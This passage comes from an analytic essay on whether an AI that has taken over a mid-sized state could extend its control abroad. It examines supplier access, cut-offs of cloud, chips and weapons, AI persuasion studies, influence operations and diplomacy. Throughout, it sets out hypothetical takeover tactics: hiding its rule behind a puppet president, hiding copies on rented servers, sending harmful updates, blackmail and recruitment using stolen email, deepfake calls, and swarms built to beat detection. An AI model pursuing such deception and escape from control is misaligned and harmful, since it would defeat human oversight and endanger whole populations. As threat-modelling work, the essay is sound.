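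TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry was consulting AI companies about tighter export controls by July 2026. On 16 October the ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology already public. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Rules like these would favour online access, which is the easiest form of export to withdraw.

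### How well would the levers work?

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that the world's networks for money and information run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal power over a hub can use it to watch others (the "panopticon effect") or shut them out (the "chokepoint effect"). Its main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT records held in the United States. In 2012, under American pressure and a new European rule, SWIFT disconnected Iran's sanctioned banks.

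Farrell and Newman's two effects roughly match supplier access and the supply cut-off, except that a software supplier can also change what its customers run. They add that a state needs suitable institutions as well as a hub to use these effects. They argue that the American government could watch the internet through American companies but had no comparable way to shut others out. The order to Anthropic suggests that this limit is weakening. It treated remote use of a model as an export, although the Commerce Department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not one. Mayer Brown calls this treatment novel, and a customer with staff in Canada has sued, though such a lawsuit would not constrain an AI that controlled the courts.

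The same point weakens suppliers' reassurances. Milward told the MPs that cutting off an ally would make little sense because technology is one of America's greatest exports, and that Microsoft would defend its government customers in American courts. Both arguments are reasonable as long as the state wants the export income and the judges are independent. But the president's system is aiming to keep recorded unrest low, and it might sacrifice the software industry to do that.

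Critics of the theory doubt that hubs give their owners as much power as this implies, and part of their argument applies well here. Gholz and Hughes (2021) studied China's 2010 restrictions on exports of rare earths, a group of industrial metals, and found that buyers and rival producers adjusted in ways that weakened the pressure. Farrell and Newman themselves expect threatened states to build ways around a hub. If a captured state cut off one customer, the others would therefore take it as a warning, as the British committee did with the order to Anthropic.

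How much the warning is worth depends on how fast a country can switch. Suppose a neighbour runs 60% of its public services on the captured state's cloud and, once cut off, restores a tenth of whatever is still missing each month. After a year it would still lack

0.6 × 0.9¹² ≈ 0.17

or about 17% of its services. Over the whole recovery it would lose the equivalent of 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6 months of all its public services. If it had prepared, and could restore 30% of the remainder each month, the loss would fall to two months' worth. The figures are invented, but on the second set a government could plausibly refuse the AI's demands, and on the first it might not last.

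The neighbour's willingness to hold out also depends on who it thinks it is dealing with. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that countries concede less to a state when they expect further conflict with it, because conceding now would weaken them next time. A neighbour that knew an AI had taken over would have strong reason to expect more demands. The AI therefore has another reason to keep the president on television, since a neighbour that believed it was in an ordinary trade dispute with him might give in.

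The companies' foreign branches might refuse to take part. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies' subsidiaries abroad to stop supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The French government ordered one of them, Dresser France, to deliver its compressors anyway, and it did. A Dutch court told another subsidiary to honour its contract, and the United States lifted the sanctions that November. Host governments could give similar orders to a cloud company's local staff today and send police to guard the building. But Dresser France had finished compressors to ship, whereas a data centre in Dublin depends every day on software, passwords and signing keys from headquarters. The Irish staff could be locked out even if they were willing to carry on. They would do better under an arrangement like S3NS, which puts the software, passwords and keys under local control beforehand.

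These objections apply mainly to the cut-off, which has to be visible to work as a threat. Supplier access can stay hidden until someone notices it being used, as the SolarWinds attackers' access did for about nine months, so it seems the greater danger to confinement. If a hidden foothold in a foreign power grid counts as decisive control, then so does the ability to send that grid a harmful update at any time. Confinement in the middle sense could then fail on the day of the takeover, before the AI had done anything abroad, for every country whose grid, police or payment system automatically installs software from the captured state.

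Governments can take this access away, but so far they have been slow. In 2017 the United States ordered its federal agencies to remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because of what the Russian state might make the company do. A ban on updates for other American customers took effect only in September 2024. That month Kaspersky used its remaining access to those customers' computers to replace its program with another company's. It had announced the replacement, but some customers found out only when they saw an antivirus program they did not recognise.

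## How far do other countries depend on its chips, machines and weapons?

Most physical goods keep working after the seller stops cooperating. If the president's country sold its neighbour 500 buses and the two then fell out, the buses would still run the next morning, although a cloud service might not. A supply cut-off stops new deliveries and spare parts, so the pressure builds over months or years. A supplier with access to goods it has already sold can interfere with them in seconds, but only if they need its updates or permission.

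How fast the pressure builds depends on how fast the goods wear out. If 1% of the buses broke down each month in a way that local mechanics could not fix, then after a year

0.99¹² ≈ 0.89

or about 89% would still be running. A stealth fighter needs far more attention. If 15% of a fleet dropped out each month, only 0.85¹² ≈ 0.14, or 14%, would be left. Both rates are guesses, but most goods are probably closer to the buses.

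Needing the maker's permission to use a machine is a newer kind of dependence. In 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and sent some of them to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away. CNN reported that the machines could not be used there because they had been locked remotely. The same lock would also have worked on machines that a farmer had paid for.

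### Where a chip comes from

No country can make an advanced AI chip by itself. American companies such as Nvidia lead in design. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the US share of world chip design at 51%, and its share of the specialised software and ready-made circuit plans that designers use at 68%.

The United States also has 47% of the market for chipmaking machines. But the Dutch company ASML makes all of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and it gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Bloomberg reported in 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

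Taiwan dominates fabrication, the step in which factories print circuits onto silicon wafers. closelooknet's *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an unsigned analysis, puts the Taiwanese company TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at 92%. This figure seems to come from an industry estimate of Taiwan's share in 2019. TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably somewhat lower now. The United States accounts for about 10% of fabrication of all kinds.

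An AI chip also needs very fast memory, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 88% of that market. Packaging then joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Taiwan does about 75% of advanced packaging, while the United States has only 3% of packaging, assembly and testing of all kinds. The Korean and Taiwanese figures also come from closelooknet and may be off by a few points, but nobody seriously disputes which countries lead.

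Several countries could therefore stop production, and none could continue it alone. In October 2025, a dispute over much simpler chips disrupted production in this way. The Dutch government had taken control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, because it feared the owner would move production and know-how out of Europe. China blocked exports from the Chinese plant that packages most of Nexperia's chips, and the company's Dutch side stopped sending wafers to that plant. Within four weeks, Honda had halted a car factory in Mexico.

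A captured state would have the same problem. The president's system runs on chips that his country almost certainly imported. If foreign suppliers refused to sell it more, the country could probably keep the system running for years on the chips it had. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, a rate of about 9% of the chips per year. Even if every fault had ruined a chip, which is very unlikely, a data centre with no spares would still have about 62% of its chips after five years (0.91⁵). But by then, AI systems abroad would be running on much better hardware.

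The system's drones may be a more urgent weakness, because a mid-sized country probably buys them abroad and the manufacturer may still be able to disable them.

### Cutting off metals and chips

In 2025 China and the United States restricted exports to each other, China mainly of raw materials and the United States of finished chips. Since April 2025 Chinese exporters have needed a separate licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including two used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). By May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford had closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets.

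In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, which would also have covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. It suspended them after talks between Presidents Xi and Trump, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The April licences remain in force. China has also paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, but not its ban on sales to the American military, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

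Buyers found ways around China's metals ban while it was in force. Reuters reported in July 2025 that unusually large amounts of antimony were reaching the United States through Thailand and Mexico. Replacing China as a supplier takes much longer. Buyers also adjusted to its 2010 restrictions on rare earths, but China still refines more than 90% of the world's supply.

American controls on AI chips work more slowly, because buyers keep the chips they already have. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. In April 2025 it extended the restrictions to the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, then reversed that decision in July. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the stronger H200.

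Chinese companies have smuggled chips and made better use of the ones they could get. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* describes Chinese efforts to keep developing computing power with older manufacturing methods and more efficient software while pursuing alternative technologies.

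Four years after the first controls, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed ones. But without the controls, the gap might have closed altogether. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

Both governments used their export controls partly to bargain, and relaxed some of them within months. An AI that did not need the export income could keep its controls in place for longer, but that would give its customers more reason to build their own factories. A neighbour that lost its supply of magnets or chips would be poorer and might make concessions. It could still refuse the AI's demands, so the takeover would remain confined in the loose sense.

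### Equipment the maker can still reach

Much of the worry about suppliers' access to physical goods concerns Chinese solar inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that grids use. Many connect to the internet so that the maker can update them. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026) reports that a handful of Chinese companies have supplied the hardware for more than 220 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity. Christoph Podewils, who heads a trade association for European solar manufacturers, told DW that control of roughly 10 gigawatts would be enough to cause major disruption.

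Ten gigawatts is less than 5% of 220 gigawatts. Solar panels rarely reach full output, so at half output an attacker would need about 9% of the panels that use Chinese inverters, and at night the attack would not work. Podewils represents companies that would gain from a ban, but even if his threshold were too low by a factor of three, an attacker on a sunny day would need only about a quarter of those panels.

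In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart some Chinese inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. Such devices could let someone get around electricity companies' firewalls. The article relies on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices were found. The US Energy Department said the functions "may not have malicious intent". The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*.

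There is better evidence that a maker's software can disable inverters in another country. In November 2024 some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that its inverters regularly check whether they have authorisation, and that these models lacked approval for the American market. Deye said a few had shown a warning, and denied controlling any remotely. If that is right, the inverters stopped without anyone giving an order, and an AI that controlled the maker could rewrite the check. DW knows of no case in which anyone has used Chinese inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

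A blackout alone might not last long. When Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power on 28 April 2025, in an outage not caused by sabotage, engineers restored almost all of it by the next morning. Chinese inverters are used in 80% of Europe's new solar systems, and a hostile manufacturer could do more lasting damage by sending an update that ruined them. Podewils says European factories could expand enough to meet demand within a couple of months.

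Governments have begun to restrict new purchases. In May 2026 the European Commission stopped EU funds under its direct management from paying for Chinese inverters. It has kept to a 1 November deadline for phasing them out, despite warnings from investors and the renewables industry (Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026)). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the restrictions to cut new solar and storage installations in central and eastern Europe by at least 5% through 2030 (Energy Global's *EU inverter restrictions could cut forecast CEE solar and storage installations*). American regulators barred most new models of foreign-made home routers in March 2026 and of connected inverters in July (Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026)). But shops can still sell models approved earlier, and the EU funding ban leaves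 existing inverters in place, so an AI that captured the supplier country next year would still have access to most of them.

Telecom companies often let the maker of their equipment maintain it remotely. In the most serious public allegation of misuse, Bloomberg reported in 2021, citing former security officials, that a Huawei update had carried spying code into an Australian network in 2012. Huawei denied it. Port cranes have caused similar alarm in the United States, where the Chinese company ZPMC built about 80% of the cranes that unload container ships. A congressional investigation in 2024 found that some cranes had modems the ports had not ordered, but the ports' trade association said it knew of no security breach through a crane.

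The evidence about vehicles is clearer because a customer published its own test. Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old Dutch bus inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus through a Romanian SIM card to install updates and run diagnostics. This gave Yutong access to the controls for the battery and power supply, so it could "in theory" stop the bus. The Dutch bus could not receive updates over the air.

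ScandAsia's *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses* reports that Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused the access. A Yutong spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company encrypts the data and uses it only to maintain and improve the vehicles. Yutong's British distributor said that remote systems could not control steering, braking or acceleration, and that it installs updates by hand with the customer's permission. Jalopnik's *Norway Discovers Its Chinese-Made Buses Can Be Remotely Turned Off* notes that the distributor's account contradicts Ruter's findings, though British buses may differ. The disagreement matters less than it seems because cutting the power stops a bus without touching its brakes.

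Ruter's remedy was fairly simple because the bus has only one connection between its critical systems and the outside. Ruter can block that connection, or delay updates and inspect them first. A well-hidden instruction might still get past the inspectors, as the one in SolarWinds' software got past the company's customers. Ruter warns that later buses, with more driver assistance and more tightly connected systems, will be harder to isolate.

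### Fighters without a kill switch

In October 2026, in the middle of a war, the American company SpaceX restricted the Starlink satellite service that Ukrainian drones use. A Ukrainian communications specialist said that the military version of the service had stopped working above about 160 kilometres an hour, that Ukraine's forces had received no warning, and that the limit had disrupted several missions (The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026)). CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026) reports that Musk, who runs SpaceX, admitted that the company had slowed the service over drone strikes, and that Ukraine later said speeds were back to normal.

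European governments had already argued over whether the United States could do something similar with the F-35, the American stealth fighter that many of its allies fly. The argument began in March 2025, after Washington stopped military aid and intelligence for Ukraine. European newspapers suggested that the jets contained a hidden "kill switch". Belgian and Swiss defence officials denied this, and no evidence of such a switch has appeared.

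TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* argues that the United States could make exported jets much less effective without a kill switch. Many of the jet's electronic components come in sealed boxes that only designated facilities may open, so customers cannot learn to repair them. An American-run computer network handles spare parts and loads mission data, including information on enemy air defences that the jet uses to plot a route that is hard to detect. American facilities process the mission data, and most customers may not test it independently outside the United States. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles and withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for.

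Even the US military struggles to get enough parts for its F-35s. *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the share of time the jets could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in financial year 2021 to 44% in 2025. A foreign buyer without American support would presumably do worse, though it could keep some jets flying for a while by taking parts from other jets.

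An AI that controlled the supplier could also send a jet false mission data, which might lead its pilot straight towards a missile battery. The jet's owners could find this harder to spot than a lack of parts, which would keep the jet on the ground. TWZ has warned that hackers could put bad information into the network.

Only Israel has negotiated the right to fly its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, but it still needs foreign parts. Suppliers also depend on their customers. The British company BAE Systems, which builds part of every F-35, gets 42% of its revenue from the United States.

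The air power analyst Justin Bronk, in RUSI's *US Weapons and European Capability Gaps*, agrees that a cut-off could eventually make a fleet unusable. But he points out that if the United States were willing to stop an ally defending itself, nearly every NATO member would have much bigger problems, because they rely on American forces to do much of the fighting. He is writing about an American government, but his point would apply at least as strongly to an AI that had captured the United States, since the allies would lose their main protector and the reliable use of their best aircraft at the same time.

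### Robots at the door

An AI with access to machines in other countries usually has nobody there to stop people from unplugging them. Robots could guard the machines, and automated factories could make the captured state less dependent on foreign suppliers.

Factories that don't need people seem further off. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but people still build, supply and repair the factories that use them. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* forecasts that AI and robots able to build more robots could make industrial output grow far faster than today. Even if that happens, an AI in one mid-sized country would have to reproduce the work of thousands of foreign companies before it could make its own advanced chips. Just one of the machines it would need, for EUV lithography, has about 100,000 parts.

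Mobile robots abroad could matter sooner, because a country can simply buy them. In 2025 the security company Alias Robotics found that a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree was sending data to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. The finding does not show that anyone had used this connection to take control. In July 2026 American regulators barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots above about two kilograms, partly because more of them now monitor and guard critical infrastructure. The ban does not cover fixed industrial robots.

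Today's humanoid robots typically run for only a few hours on a battery, and a determined engineer could probably push past one, but better robots would be harder to get past. If the neighbour had bought a hundred of the better robots from the president's country to guard its electricity substations, an update could make them lock the gates and keep engineers away from the switches. The neighbour's army could force its way in if its own equipment did not come from the same supplier.

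## Could it win over people and governments abroad?

The neighbour's army would attack the substations only if its government ordered it to, so an AI that could talk the government out of attacking would not need robots to guard them. Such influence could take three forms. Mass persuasion aims to change what millions of people believe. Targeted influence uses money, threats or trusted advice on a few people with power or access, such as a minister's aide or a power-station engineer. Open diplomacy is possible because a captured state that still looks legitimate can trade, sign treaties and make offers in its own name.

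How much influence the AI would need depends on what it wanted. To delay a foreign response, it would only have to keep a parliament arguing for a few months. To keep one country out of a sanctions agreement, it would have to win over one hesitant government. Putting an ally in power would be much harder. Even then, confinement in the middle sense would fail only if the ally used something like the police or the power grid as the AI wished, and loose confinement would hold as long as the country could still vote the ally out.

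### Nine minutes with a chatbot

The best evidence on mass persuasion comes from experiments in which people discuss politics with an AI. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, they moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points.

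The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. Tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than one point. In the most persuasive settings, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. With extra training, an open-weight model with only 8 billion parameters became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Copies of the AI hidden abroad would therefore not need much hardware to argue persuasively.

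Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the favoured candidate rose by two to three points out of 100. In Scientific American, David Rand, one of the researchers, called this "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than that of campaign advertisements. The shifts were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, at around ten points for people who had opposed the candidate. They were larger again when the topic was a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters probably care even less about sanctions on a mid-sized foreign country than about that proposal, so their views on sanctions might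 be easy to change.

Much of the effect fades. About a third remained after a month in Lin and colleagues' experiment, and 36% to 42% in the British one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer. They first set AI models against 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. (When the researchers limited a model to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI.) A median of ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

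An AI trying to stop sanctions might not have to change anyone's mind. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used chatbots to urge people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, mostly among people who already supported the cause. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Some of the neighbour's citizens surely oppose sanctions already, and persuading them to write to their members of parliament may be easier than changing other people's minds.

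### From a paid conversation to an election

Participants in all of these experiments were paid to stay for the whole conversation. In Lin and colleagues' study, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In ordinary life, people can leave the conversation, and most never raise the subject.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot can change people's political views covertly. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. That group's attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely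 opinions vary). Another group had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end of the study, and their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the equivalent shifts would be roughly 1 percentage point for the covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

The chatbot's hidden campaign for basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economics. This rarity doesn't fully explain the campaign's failure, because users who gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more often and were no more persuaded. The group with the persuasive chatbot also rated it as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

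This offers only limited reassurance that an AI in control of a chatbot company couldn't quietly turn foreign users against their own governments. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and kept them restrained. Retraining the model to be persuasive, or feeding it slanted sources, might have had a larger effect. On the other hand, they paid people to use the chatbot and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, both of which may have made persuasion easier.

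A rough sum shows why reach matters so much. Suppose that a month before an election one voter in twenty has a long, persuasive conversation with the AI, that it moves each of them by 10 points, and that 40% of the effect lasts until polling day. The average shift across all voters is

0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2

points. Even if every point of opinion became a point of votes, which is generous, that would decide only a very close election. To get a shift of two points, the AI would have to hold such a conversation with half the electorate.

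### Seventy newspapers with hardly any readers

Concealed campaigns can reach people who would never choose to debate a chatbot. The best-studied example is Russia's use of fake Twitter accounts before the American election of 2016. Eady and colleagues (Nature Communications, 2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users during the campaign and worked out which of them could have seen the Russian posts. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of those who saw many posts were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no measurable link between seeing the posts and any change in attitudes or voting. Their study did not cover the emails that Russian hackers stole from the Democratic Party. Newspapers and television reported on those emails for weeks, and nobody has measured the effect well.

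AI has since made such campaigns much cheaper to run, but they have not gained many readers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two operations from China, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one from Russia. Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for posts that stay within a single community on one platform, to six. Of the eight operations Anthropic rated, four fell in the lowest two categories and none in the highest two.

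| Operation | What it produced | Known reach | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Tweets in batches of 50 | No sign of real readers | 1 | Anthropic |
| Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs | Comments and cartoons | Little or no engagement | 1 | OpenAI |
| French advertising agency, for paying clients | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little engagement | 2 | Anthropic |
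| Russian promotion of a supposed think tank | Social media posts and Telegram channels | Few views per post, but 10,000–20,000 followers for most channels | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts for a local radio station | Daily FM broadcasts | 4 | Anthropic |

The companies can see only campaigns that use their own models, and they stopped some of these before the campaigns could build an audience. An AI that ruled a state would write its own material, so no company could stop it by banning an account. Some human operators already avoid the American companies' scrutiny. OpenAI reports that a Chinese strategy for online influence emphasises running open-weight models on the operators' own machines. The low figures therefore cover only the campaigns that the companies caught, and better ones may have gone undetected.

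Still, only established broadcasters reliably brought an audience. Anthropic found that material reached the most real people when state media carried it by radio, satellite or global television. An AI that captured a state would get that state's broadcasters on the first day. But reaching an audience does not guarantee the intended result. Russian state media spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 2025, and her party kept its majority.

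Romania is the most worrying recent case. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known candidate friendly to Russia, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election after a surge of support on TikTok. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the result after the intelligence services described a coordinated campaign on his behalf. Nobody has established how many votes the campaign won him, or how much of it Moscow organised. The country's institutions did stop him, but they cancelled a national vote to do so. A different candidate won when Romania held the election again in May 2025.

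### A crowd that isn't there

AI may change how these campaigns work as well as what they cost. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) argues that many AI agents could work together to join online communities under invented identities and fake agreement. Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* identifies this illusion of agreement as the main danger. Someone in a parents' group might ignore one stranger's argument against sanctions, but find it harder to ignore 30 familiar members who all seem to share it.

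This warning about what swarms could do is not based on any measured effect. The chatbot experiments don't settle the question either, because they tested the arguments of one chatbot on one person at a time. Parts of the idea have already worked, though. In 2024 and 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum over about four months. The forum's members didn't know the accounts were run by AI until the moderators told them. A group that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement had an AI read about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts.

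Schroeder and colleagues' proposed defences include looking for statistically unlikely levels of agreement. That should catch careless swarms, but a careful one could have its fake personas argue about football and taxes for a year before agreeing about the president.

### Bribes, threats and a voice on the phone

Winning over one official may be worth more than winning over a hundred thousand voters, and states have long used bribery and blackmail to do it. In November 2025 a London court sentenced Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament, to ten and a half years in prison for taking bribes to make statements that favoured Russia. In 1954 the KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, in a homosexual encounter, which was then a crime under British law. Blackmailed with the photographs, he passed naval secrets to the KGB until 1962.

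An AI might not need a body to recruit people, because its recruits would not necessarily have to meet anyone. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years and never told his handlers his name. In 2024 a young Englishman, Dylan Earl, organised an arson attack on a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, after contact with Russia's Wagner Group over Telegram. Christina Chapman of Arizona kept dozens of laptops running in her house so that North Koreans could pose as American staff. They got jobs at 309 American companies and earned more than $17 million. The president's system could use helpers like her to rent buildings, open bank accounts and plug in machines.

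Some people will help a misaligned AI without knowing it. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals who had used deepfakes to impersonate his finance chief and colleagues on a video call. The AI could use a similar call to tell a night-shift engineer to leave a substation gate open.

AI already helps people try to recruit informants abroad. Anthropic describes an operator, probably working for the Chinese state, who tried to recruit people in Syria to report on Uyghur units in the Syrian army. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also played an expert who checked the deception for mistakes, and helped the operator pick out people who were short of money or separated from their families. Anthropic does not say whether anyone accepted,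 and it has only low confidence in the link to China's security services.

An AI could approach thousands of people at once, but anyone it approached might report it. If, to use invented rates, one person in 500 agreed to help and one in 50 went to the police, approaching 1,000 people would produce two recruits and 20 police reports. A good counter-intelligence service would probably notice such a campaign long before the AI had placed anyone important. The AI would do better to read stolen email first and approach only the few people with large debts or a secret, but that would also limit how many it could recruit.

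Advice could be more useful to the AI than betrayal. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI services for a second opinion. Suppose a minister's assistant ran on a model from the captured state. Unlike Velez and colleagues' chatbot, it would not have to wait for an opening, because the minister would bring up sanctions every morning. It could influence the minister without lying, by putting the costs of sanctions first and the benefits several pages later. Unlike the president, the minister would have civil servants, rivals and newspapers to contradict the AI, though many of them might be asking the same assistant.

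### The honest offer

Open diplomacy may be the most effective of the three methods, and it needs no false accounts. The captured state has an embassy, a seat at the United Nations, and goods to sell. Every fact in its offers could be true. The AI would only have to hide that it was making them, by keeping the president on television.

States already buy each other's support in this way. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% on average while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. In 2016 a Chinese state company bought a majority stake in the Greek port of Piraeus. In June 2017 Greece blocked a European Union statement at the UN that would have criticised China's human rights record. The Greek government called the criticism unproductive, and nobody has shown that the port deal was the reason Greece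 blocked the statement.

Rules that require everyone to agree make this kind of influence much stronger. EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 governments. If the AI had a 3% chance of winning over any one of them, independently of the others, its chance of winning over at least one would be

1 − 0.97²⁷ ≈ 0.56

or about 56%. If sanctions needed only a majority, its chance of blocking them would be close to zero. A single government can do real damage even when it eventually gives way. In May 2022 Hungary, which depended on Russian oil, held up an EU embargo on that oil for about four weeks and secured an exemption for supplies that came by pipeline. But the other 26 can also act on their own, and a threat as serious as an AI takeover might well persuade them to.

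The captured state could also support friendly parties abroad. In 2014 the National Front, a French far-right party, borrowed about €9 million from a Russian-owned bank, and its leader lost the next two presidential elections. On average, however, foreign help has gained votes. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 elections between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union, and later Russia, tried to help one side. He estimated that the help raised that side's vote share by about three percentage points on average, and that open help worked better than secret help. The United States and the Soviet Union were superpowers, so a mid-sized country could expect less. Many countries also ban foreign money in politics.

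A highly capable AI could give a president things to offer other countries that no superpower has had. Suppose the president's system designs a drug that cures a common cancer, and independent doctors confirm that it works. The president offers it at cost to any country that signs a treaty promising not to interfere in his country. A government that refused would have to tell its own patients why they should die for the freedom of thirty million foreigners. Most governments would probably sign.

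The offer could expose the AI, because a country that had never produced an important drug would have to explain where this one came from, and a better drug would be stronger evidence that an AI had made it. Governments that suspected this might take the drug, copy it and ignore the treaty. But they might also want the next drug, and a government waiting for a cure for dementia would have a reason not to ask who really runs the president's country.

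### Time, and an invitation

None of this gives the AI the kind of control over a foreign state that commanding its police would. Voters can forget, bribed politicians can go to prison, and allies in office have their own aims. A government that signed the treaty could still break it. Influence alone would therefore rarely break confinement in the loose sense, and it usually wouldn't break it in the middle sense either.

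Influence abroad would mainly buy time for the AI's other channels. If a friendly government and a few thousand letters delay sanctions by six months, the AI has six more months to hide copies of itself on rented servers and gain access to power grids, while customers of its companies keep installing their updates. Those channels also make influence easier. Stolen email shows which minister is in debt, and after a week of power cuts a government will be more open to an offer of cheap electricity.

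The exception would be a foreign ruler who bought the system for his own police, since the AI would then gain decisive control of a second country. Suppose the neighbour's parliament has postponed its sanctions vote until the autumn. In the meantime, its interior minister visits the president's capital, notices how quiet the streets are, and asks what the system costs.

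## Does it matter which country is captured?

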